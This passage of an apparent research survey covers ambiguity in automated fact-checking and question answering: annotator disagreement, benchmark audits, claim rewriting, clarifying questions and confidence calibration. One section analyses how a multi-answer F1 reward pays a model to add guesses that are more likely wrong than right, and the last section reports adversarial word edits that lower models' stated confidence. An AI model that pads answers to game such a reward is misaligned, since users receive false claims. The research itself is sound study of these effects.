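Here $x$ is the input, $Y$ is the model's answer or verdict, and $C$ is a clarification that specifies what the input means. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one verdict is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain.

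Suppose a verifier gives even odds on both claims. For the drinking-age claim, naming the country settles the verdict, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. For the bridge claim, there is nothing to clarify, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A verifier that reports only "50% supported" gives the same output in both cases.

Even two terms are too few, because the second covers both conflicting sources and missing sources, which call for different responses. A question with a false premise fits neither term, since no clarification would give it a right answer.

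Adding labels helps only partly. AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos object that cherry-picking is only one kind of ambiguity and implies intent. Their scheme replaces *not enough information* with *ambiguous*, for claims whose verdict depends on the reading, and *unsubstantiated*, for evidence that does not address the claim. Their annotators found these two labels particularly hard to tell apart and sometimes needed several rounds to agree.

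### What disagreement among annotators reveals

AmbiFC is a dataset of claims that were unclear from the start. Annotators made the claims from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, with as few changes as possible. Annotators then judged each section of the relevant Wikipedia article, whereas FEVER used only introductions. Two people judged every section, and three more judged it if either found evidence there. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which has 10,987 claims.

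For about 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it. This happened when the verdict depended on place or time, as with the drinking age.

Annotators also disagreed about single sections. They split between *supported* and *neutral* in 20,366 cases, between *refuted* and *neutral* in 10,778, and between *supported* and *refuted* in 6,248. They thus disagreed about whether a section settles the claim about five times as often as they disagreed about whether it supports or refutes it. Agreement was 0.36 overall (0 is chance) and 0.52 for introductions. FEVER uses only introductions, which probably made its labels look more certain than they would for whole articles. A model trained on FEVER to pick out evidence sentences scored an F1 of 75.4% on FEVER and 19.8% on the new data.

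The first version of AmbiFC used a statistical method to merge the votes into one label per section. The final version, which Glockner and colleagues published in 2024, trained verifiers to predict a distribution over labels. According to Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, it also showed that annotator agreement correlates with the kinds of inference a claim requires, such as working out what a speaker implies. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the language rather than from careless annotation.

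*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples for judging whether one text follows from another. Individual annotators could recognise ambiguity, and the ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. One annotator who writes down two readings may therefore provide more information than several who each choose a label.

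But some disagreement comes from poor reading. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos tested their annotators with the claim "Gold is the highest an album can go" and a passage that lists gold, platinum, multi-platinum and diamond awards in that order. When asked to correct the claim, 15% of the annotators wrote that platinum is the highest and 6% that multi-platinum is. They apparently stopped at the first sentence that refuted the claim. A dataset that treats every split vote as a sign of ambiguity will include such mistakes.

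### An audit of fact-checking benchmarks

Seo and colleagues looked for ambiguity in 1,749 examples drawn from 14 existing benchmarks. Four large models judged each example, and in 40% of the examples at least one model disagreed with the original label. GPT-4o-mini then assessed whether the disagreeing model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers inspected each of the 344 examples that remained.

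The researchers judged 159 examples ambiguous (9.1% of the whole set), 117 mislabelled (6.7%) and only 68 clear mistakes by the model. Four out of five apparent errors in this group were not clearly model mistakes, though the group contained only cases where the model's reasoning looked good. The researchers initially agreed on just 52.4% of the examples.

They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

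| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a full name and the document only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The statement calls "no offense was meant" an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The statement relies on a nickname that the document does not explain |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

In the nickname example, which comes from a football report, a model took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same club and judged the claim supported. Manchester United is nicknamed the Red Devils, but a reader who doesn't follow football couldn't learn this from the document. The claim has only one sensible reading, but whether the verdict is right depends on how much background knowledge a verifier may assume.

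This category and the contextual one are therefore broader than ambiguity in the strict sense. Contextual cases include documents with incomplete information, which is close to a lack of evidence. Only the linguistic cases, about 47 in total (2.7% of all examples), clearly involve several readings or vague terms.

The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form ClearFacts. These are macro F1 scores for five of the nine verifiers they ranked, with their ranks in brackets:

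| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, the only fine-tuned verifier in the ranking, fell from second to fifth after the cleaning. Ambiguity may not be the only cause, because the cleaning also corrected labels, and less than a point separates fourth from sixth. Still, when 16% of the test examples were doubtful, this small verifier ranked above models that beat it by two to four points on clear cases.

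The scores on GrayFacts are misleading. o1 scored a macro F1 of 9.4, while guessing would give about 50. GrayFacts includes only examples where a large model disagreed with the original label, and the researchers used those same labels for scoring. Any verifier that resembles the four models used for selection will therefore score badly. MiniCheck's higher score may mean only that it resembles them less. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks' different conventions for borderline cases are another reason.

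Agreement between models is more informative because it does not depend on the labels. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts and 69.2% of GrayFacts.

Instructions also matter more for ambiguous cases. With one prompt, the models had to accept anything that the document strongly implies. Another gave nine worked examples and required the models to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised o1's score on ClearFacts by only about three points, but its share of *supported* verdicts on GrayFacts fell from 87% to 60% for the contextual cases and from 81% to 55% for the linguistic cases. The verdict on many of these examples depends on the standard of proof, which most benchmarks don't state.

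The audit cannot show how common ambiguity is in the original benchmarks because the researchers' strict filter had already discarded about 42% of the statements. The true share would be about 5% if none of those were ambiguous and nearly half if all of them were. The researchers also never inspected examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

Estimates of how many questions are ambiguous vary just as widely. AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, adds further plausible answers to real search questions, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that over half of those questions were ambiguous. For TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts, they used a language model's labels to estimate the share at about 16%.

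### Hedging the verdict or rewriting the claim

No single response suits every kind of unclear input, and each needs training data that ordinary datasets lack:

| Response | Suits | Training data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over verdicts | Vague terms | Several separate annotations per claim |
| Rewriting the claim | Vague terms, missing details | Unclear claims paired with clear versions |
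| A verdict or answer for each reading | A few readings, all of them answerable | All valid answers, with evidence for each |
| Correcting the premise | False premises | Questions with the false premise marked and corrected |
| Asking the user | Missing details, if the user can reply | Labels for unclear inputs, the intended answers, and someone to reply |

The simplest change is to train on soft labels, which assign a probability to each verdict instead of selecting one. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built these labels from annotators' confidence, second choices and disagreements. Classifiers trained on them were more accurate and better calibrated, even on a test that accepted only one label per example.

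Soft labels are expensive, though, and five votes give only a rough estimate of how readers split. If 60% of all readers would call a claim supported, the share among five annotators has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5}$, or 22 percentage points. The result is also hard to use, because a user who sees "60% supported" can't tell whether to name a country, define a word or look for a better source.

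When sources conflict, it would be more helpful to identify where they disagree. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, by Sun, Warren and colleagues, presents a method that finds the passages that agree or conflict and uses them to generate an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

A rewritten claim can show the user what the verdict depends on. For DIS2DIS, a dataset of 1,501 items, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos had annotators revise unclear claims until the evidence plainly supported them. "You can get held back in 7th grade", for example, became a claim about certain countries. Each revision went to a new annotator, who could accept it or revise it again. If three revisions did not produce agreement, the researchers treated the claim as unsubstantiated. About half the claims needed only one edit.

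They then fine-tuned a small model with 250 million parameters. It writes several candidate revisions and picks the one most similar to the rest, on the theory that this is the version most people would accept. Human judges rated 50 test items:

| Source of the revision | Successful, all claims | Successful, ambiguous subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged claim | 27% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B with eight examples | 67% | 60% |
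| Fine-tuned model | 72% | 74% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 85% |

The fine-tuned model's lead over Llama is not statistically significant. Automatic scoring would not have shown any progress, because the unchanged claim scored higher on word and meaning overlap than any model's output.

The revision does not show whether the original speaker was right. Annotators chose the reading that the evidence supports, and Staliūnaitė and Vlachos stress that the speaker may not have intended it. So a false claim about the Cambodian king's political power can turn into a true one about his influence. A fact-checker would have to display both versions. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos also warn that people could use such data to train models that obscure claims.

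### Giving an answer for each reading

If a question has a few valid answers, a model could give all of them. Ordinary training discourages this. When the reference answer to the *Jungle Book* question is Sterling Holloway, a model that gives another valid answer, "Scarlett Johansson", gets no reward.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, found the missing answers automatically:

1. Five models that can search Wikipedia each answered a question 16 times.
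2. The researchers removed answers equivalent to the reference. They also dropped all answers from any model that never found the reference, since it was probably not good enough for the question.
3. Four commercial models checked whether the search results supported each remaining answer, and a vote decided.
4. A language model merged different wordings of the same answer.

This produced extra answers for 19.0% of 49,938 questions. The share was 27.6% in MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

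They then trained a model with reinforcement learning. The reward rises with an F1 score over whole answers:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{answers given}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{valid answers}}$$

For the *Jungle Book* question, which has two valid answers, a response that names one scores 0.67 and a response that names both scores 1. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on this score over four benchmarks of multi-step questions, compared with 46.2% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model.

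The reward has a cost for factuality. Naming both correct actors and one wrong one gives 0.8, more than naming a single correct actor. Suppose a model knows one of the two answers and could guess the other with probability $q$ of being right. A wrong guess lowers the score to 0.5, so guessing pays if

$$q + 0.5\,(1 - q) > 0.67,$$

that is, if $q$ is above one third. On a question with two valid answers, the reward therefore favours adding a second answer that is more likely wrong than right. For questions with only one valid answer, an extra guess always lowers the score, which limits the problem if most training questions are clear. An error by the four checking models would also turn a false answer into a rewarded one.

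Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer questions, whereas a verifier would need to give a verdict for each reading of a claim. AmbiFC comes close to providing such verdicts because it labels each section separately. A section on British law can support the drinking-age claim while one on American law refutes it.

A model can list only the readings it has learned. Tang and colleagues distinguish the valid answers to a question from those a particular model can produce. A model that has never learned about the 1967 film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so checking its answers for consistency will not reveal the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues found that larger models produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full set.

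One method estimates which answers a model can reach by asking it several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, then responds to that question repeatedly. The method keeps the original answer if the model gives it reliably. This method was the best at recovering the valid answers in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, it checks for consistency, so it could also keep a false answer that the model gives reliably.

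### Correcting a premise

Listing answers doesn't help when the question has a false premise. The right response to "Why did Yo-Yo Ma give up the cello for the flute?" is that he didn't. To learn this, a model needs questions in which someone has marked the false premise and written a correction, along with similar questions whose premises are true. Without the questions with true premises, it could learn to deny every premise.

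Staliūnaitė and Vlachos cite related data from Yu and colleagues (2023), who edited loaded questions to remove what they presuppose. A question without the presupposition, such as "Did Yo-Yo Ma give up the cello?", can safely be answered "no". But silently changing a question doesn't tell the user about the mistake.

Tian and colleagues' factuality tuning is unlikely to teach a model to reject false premises, because its biography prompts ask about real people and contain none. Its scoring could also miss answers that accept a false premise, because the method splits each answer into single claims. A claim such as "he wanted a new challenge" does not reveal the false premise unless the checker is also given the question it answers.

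### Asking the user

A model can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing what the user meant. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) studied this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* using PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In a typical unclear question, the user asks for an amount without giving the year, when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One covers when to ask. A model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The other covers what to ask, and measures how much the user's reply $u$ helps:

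$$\text{gain} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, $y^*$ the correct answer, and $h$ the conversation up to and including the clarifying question. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A reply that adds nothing useful earns nothing. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer:

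| Method | Score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When it was only prompted, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations that included clarifying questions, it never asked for clarification. It learned to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones only through reinforcement learning.

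Even so, around 60% of the model's clarification requests would be unnecessary on PACIFIC, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones for every 100 it receives. The word-overlap score does not penalize the unnecessary requests.

Always asking a clarifying question did worse than always answering on PACIFIC but better on AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous. There, it got 7.6% exactly right, compared with 5.8% for always answering.

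*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) penalizes a model for asking questions as it works out what a speaker in a dialogue is referring to. Before training, the model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version that never asked. Its questions brought no gain in accuracy, so they would not have been worth asking however small the penalty. With the penalty included, the model earned a reward of 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the version that never asked.

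Training can fix this in a simple setting. One trained model asked for clarification in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and scored 0.938. Nearly all its decisions followed one rule, which was to ask whenever more than one candidate remained. Open questions don't come with a list of candidates, so a model must first detect that a question has more than one reading.

A model that asks a clarifying question also has to ask about the right thing. Lee and colleagues look for the words that cause the uncertainty. In their example, a man wearing a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he wanted to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a business or the side of a river. These uncertainties overlap, since a bank robber is unlikely to be at a riverbank. Their method therefore gives each phrase a Shapley value, which is the reduction in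 uncertainty from clarifying that phrase, averaged over every order in which the phrases could be clarified.

Suppose that clarifying "the bank" alone removes 0.9 bits of uncertainty, clarifying "the man" alone removes 0.6, and clarifying both removes 1. Clarifying "the bank" removes 0.9 bits if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.65. The value for "the man" is 0.35, and the two add up to 1 bit. A system that can ask only one question needs only the figures for clarifying each phrase alone, 0.9 and 0.6, and would ask about the bank.

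This approach assumes that the user can answer a clarifying question. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the user in both training and testing, and told it the intended meaning of each question. A person who asks who played the snake in *The Jungle Book* may not know that there are two films. For such a user, a short answer that names both actors and their films is more useful than a question about which version they meant.

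## Calibration under ambiguity and attack

A system that has to choose between answering, asking for clarification and staying silent needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. This estimate is called confidence and is usually a number between 0 and 1. A verifier can report its confidence in each verdict, and an answering model can do the same for each answer.

### What calibration measures

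If a verifier is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, state the condition for any yes-or-no outcome $Y$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q] = q,$$

where $q$ is the reported probability that $Y$ is 1. Here, $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

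The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ of each answer and its outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

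Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and lower is better for both measures.

Suppose two verifiers each judge ten claims and get six right:

| | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 60% on every verdict | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Verifier B | 90% on the six right verdicts, 40% on the four wrong ones | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1 |

For verifier B, the gap is 0.1 on six verdicts and 0.4 on the other four, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.22$. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

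Verifier A is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence every time, so its confidence is useless for finding its errors. Verifier B is poorly calibrated, but a simple rescaling would fix that because its confidence always separates right from wrong. No rescaling can help A. Dai and colleagues make the same point about a model that reports the overall base rate for every case. The Brier score ranks B higher because it reflects both calibration and separation.

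ECE can also miss errors inside a bin. Suppose answers with 62% confidence are right 78% of the time, and equally many answers with 78% confidence are right 62% of the time. In a bin from 60% to 80%, confidence and accuracy both average 70%, so the ECE is zero even though the more confident answers are less accurate. Small test sets, on the other hand, inflate ECE. With 25 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will be off by about 6 points on average by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model will get a positive ECE.

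Another difficulty is that a real claim usually has one recorded label, which can't show whether 70% was the right probability for that claim. Dai and colleagues instead simulate cases whose exact probabilities they know, so they can check each reported probability individually. One of their memos describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, whose true probability of defaulting within a year is 12.3%. But the uncertainty in these cases comes from facts missing from the memo, not from a question with several readings.

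### Where confidence comes from

The source of a confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives to its own words. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Longer answers score lower just because they have more tokens, and researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Verifiers that output a single label avoid both problems.

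These probabilities often need rescaling. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o factual questions with four answer options, of which it got 63.7% right. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores $z$ by a constant $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \max\ \text{softmax}(z / \tau)$$

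Kumaran and colleagues chose the $\tau$ that minimised ECE on a separate set of 1,000 questions. It was 4.1, which means that GPT-4o's probabilities were far too extreme. With only two options, this value would turn 99% into 75%. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. Temperature scaling improves only the ECE. It never changes how answers rank by confidence when there are two options, so AUROC stays the same, but the ranking can change with four options, although Kumaran and colleagues treat it as fixed.

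Another approach is to ask the question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same, which it tests by checking whether each implies the other. In its simplest form, if a share $s_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k s_k \log_2 s_k.$$

If 17 of 20 answers to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The full version also weights the groups by the probabilities of their answers. Grouping answers by meaning removes the problem of competing wordings, but it requires many answers per question.

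A third method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. The model can also state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than rescaled token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence still added some information about when a model would decline to answer, so the two measures probably capture different parts of what the model has computed.

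None of these methods checks an answer against external facts. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent, so they miss answers that are consistently wrong. Tian and colleagues' factuality tuning without reference text may make this worse, because rewarding consistency can also make a model's answers agree more on false claims.

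### One number for three problems

Consider what a model's answers look like when someone asks three questions several times each:

| Question | Repeated answers | Measured uncertainty | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear question about a fact the model doesn't know | Different, mostly wrong | High | Look it up or abstain |
| "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." | Different, all right | High | Answer |
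| "When was that building constructed?" | Often the same | Low | Ask which building |

High uncertainty in the first two rows calls for opposite responses, and the question in the last row seems safe to answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how much this matters in practice, using 539 triplets that each contain three versions of the same question. The researchers started with 592 questions from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), a dataset of questions with several valid answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each question to produce the three versions. The first has only one right answer, and the second accepts any one of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is the first version with a key detail removed. One example asks which Indo-Aryan language "mainly spoken in that region" is officially recognised in India, without naming the region.

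People checked every question and corrected or discarded 41% of the ambiguous ones and 16% of those with a single answer. GPT-5 tended to remove either so much from a question that it became meaningless, or so little that one reading remained more likely than the others.

The researchers then tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers first:

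$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

$A$ is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the share of discarded answers rises from zero to 75%. A PRR of 1 means the method discards every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 means it is no better than discarding at random.

If one of four answers is wrong, discarding answers at random leaves accuracy at 75% on average. Perfect discarding removes the wrong answer first, so accuracy is 75% with all four answers and 100% after one, two or three discards, an average of 93.75%. A method that discards a right answer first and the wrong one second has accuracies of 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 85.4%. Its PRR is $(85.4 - 75)/(93.75 - 75)$, or about 0.56.

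These are averages over the five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement with other answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

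All 16 methods did best on clear questions with one right answer. When a question has several valid answers, measured uncertainty rises even if the model is right. If a model splits all its probability equally among $N$ valid answers, each has a probability of $1/N$, and the measured uncertainty is $\log N$. With four valid answers, the model appears only 25% confident in each, although any answer it gives will be correct.

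Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. Models picked one reading and kept to it, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on clear questions that they got wrong. They asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five models never asked, partly because the prompt required a one-sentence reply with only the answer.

This pattern is less consistent in the weaker models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, several of the 16 uncertainty methods did slightly better on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one. The researchers suggest that these models have often learned only one of the valid answers and therefore repeat it. If so, stronger models' uncertainty scores get worse on these questions because those models have learned more of the valid answers.

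Results for stated confidence vary a great deal between models. The last two rows come from a smaller experiment with newer reasoning models:

| Model | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
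| GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were correct on questions with one right answer, but almost useless on questions with several. GPT-4.1 scored highest on questions with one right answer, at 0.855, but that score is based on only 28 wrong answers out of 539. On questions with several valid answers, GPT-5.4's stated confidence held up better than measures of agreement, the best of which fell from 0.745 to 0.392. The problem persists in newer models, and the best method now depends on the model.

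The drop for ambiguous questions is partly an effect of the scoring. The test counts every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matches the intended answer, so adding these questions raises GPT-4.1's error rate from 5% to 53%. PRR can change with the error rate, while AUROC is less sensitive to it. With the ambiguous questions added, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell only from 0.731 to 0.715 for semantic entropy and rose slightly for answer probability. For stated confidence, however, it fell from 0.921 to 0.662, a loss that the higher error rate does not explain.

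### Whether the scores fail or only weaken

*Why Don't You Know?* builds on a more pessimistic result. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that methods that do well on unambiguous questions perform almost randomly on ambiguous ones. They also proved a theorem about measures that rely on the consistency of a model's answers or on comparing the models in an ensemble. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise it, these measures are certain to correlate with a model's knowledge gaps only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the question or the data.

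A small example shows why this condition matters. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B. Let $p^*(y)$ be the true probability of each answer and $p(y)$ the probability that the model gives it. One way to measure the knowledge gap is the distance between the two:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_y p^*(y) \log_2 \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Gap if only A is right | Gap if A and B are equally valid |
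|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 99% A, 1% B | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 2.33 bits |

If only A is right, the model with the higher entropy has the larger gap, so entropy is a useful warning. If both answers are valid, that model has the smaller gap, and someone who sees only the entropy can't tell which case applies.

The claim about near-random performance depends on the experiments, because a measure without a guarantee may still work. According to *Entropy Is Not Enough*, a shorter account of the same work, the experiments use two question-answering datasets with known answer probabilities. This kind of test is strict, because a model that has learned both answers but always outputs A has a large gap in the table, even though its answer is never wrong.

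Yang and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in *MAQA*. They tested five methods of measuring a model's own uncertainty on questions about world knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Entropy and consistency remained good measures when questions had several answers, but stated confidence and the probability of the most likely answer became less reliable.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Most MAQA questions call for every valid answer. A model that has learned both factions in the English Civil War can list both every time, so consistency still indicates knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* asked for only one of the answers, so the same model could name either side and its answers no longer agreed. Neither setting matches that of an ambiguous question, which a model may misread and still answer consistently.

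In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy also kept a PRR of more than 0.42 in every setting, compared with the 0 expected from a random method. So agreement between answers remains useful when questions are unclear, but it misses many more errors than tests on clear questions would suggest. Another measure, designed to isolate knowledge gaps by checking how much a model's answer depends on earlier answers in its prompt, did worse. In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, its PRR on AmbigQA was 0.014, practically random.

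### Predicting ambiguity separately

If one number can't distinguish a knowledge gap from an unclear question, the obvious remedy is a second number. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous. It works from uncertainty measures, including how ten sampled answers fall into groups. They also trained two networks that predict whether an answer is wrong, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous questions, and combined them:

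$$\text{predicted error} = (1 - \hat{a})\,E_{\text{clear}}(x) + \hat{a}\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the uncertainty measures. High entropy can then count strongly against an answer if the question is clear, but only weakly if it is ambiguous.

For example, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers, 256 (all levels) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). A model using semantic entropy alone predicted a 73.8% chance of error, although the answer was right. A related version of the method, which adjusts the error score directly for ambiguity, reduced the predicted chance of error to nearly zero.

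The classifier is weak. On AmbigQA, which has human labels for ambiguity, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73, meaning it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the labels, its AUROC was about 0.62. The classifier gave even the Pac-Man example only a 53% chance of being ambiguous, and it gave 44% to the clear question of how many lines a sonnet has. These results still improve on 2023 work cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, in which no method of predicting ambiguity from a model's outputs did meaningfully better than chance.

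Despite the weak classifier, predictions of error improved. These are PRR scores for Qwen3 14B:

| Dataset | Uncertainty measure | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With the dataset's ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| | All measures together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
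| | Dependence on earlier answers | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| | All measures together | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large for single measures but small once the system already uses all of them. Strangely, the classifier's unreliable predictions of ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But in the fourth row, the labels brought no gain, while the predictions almost tripled the score. The classifier has probably picked up other signs that an answer is wrong, and if so, much of the improvement has little to do with ambiguity. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results.

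Training a model to give more varied answers did not remove the need for the classifier. Errors were only marginally easier to detect in models fine-tuned this way than in the originals, and the ambiguity estimate helped with these models too. The classifier must be trained on questions labeled for ambiguity, and most factuality datasets lack these labels.

### Small edits and stated confidence

Confidence can also change when the question has hardly changed. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models for an answer and a percentage, then searched for small edits that lowered the percentage. They used questions on medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. The table gives results for one kind of edit, which replaces, swaps or removes words:

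| Model | Average drop in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Average drop on those questions | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% |

The average drop in confidence is small because most questions were unaffected. Where confidence did drop, it dropped enough to matter for a system that relies on it. Asking the model to rate each step of its reasoning made its confidence less stable. With this method, GPT-3.5's average confidence on the everyday-reasoning questions fell from 85.5% to 66.9%.

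Obadinma and Zhu required edited questions to stay similar to the originals, but similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning, as Cen and colleagues showed for claims. Some of the changed answers and lower confidence scores may therefore be correct.

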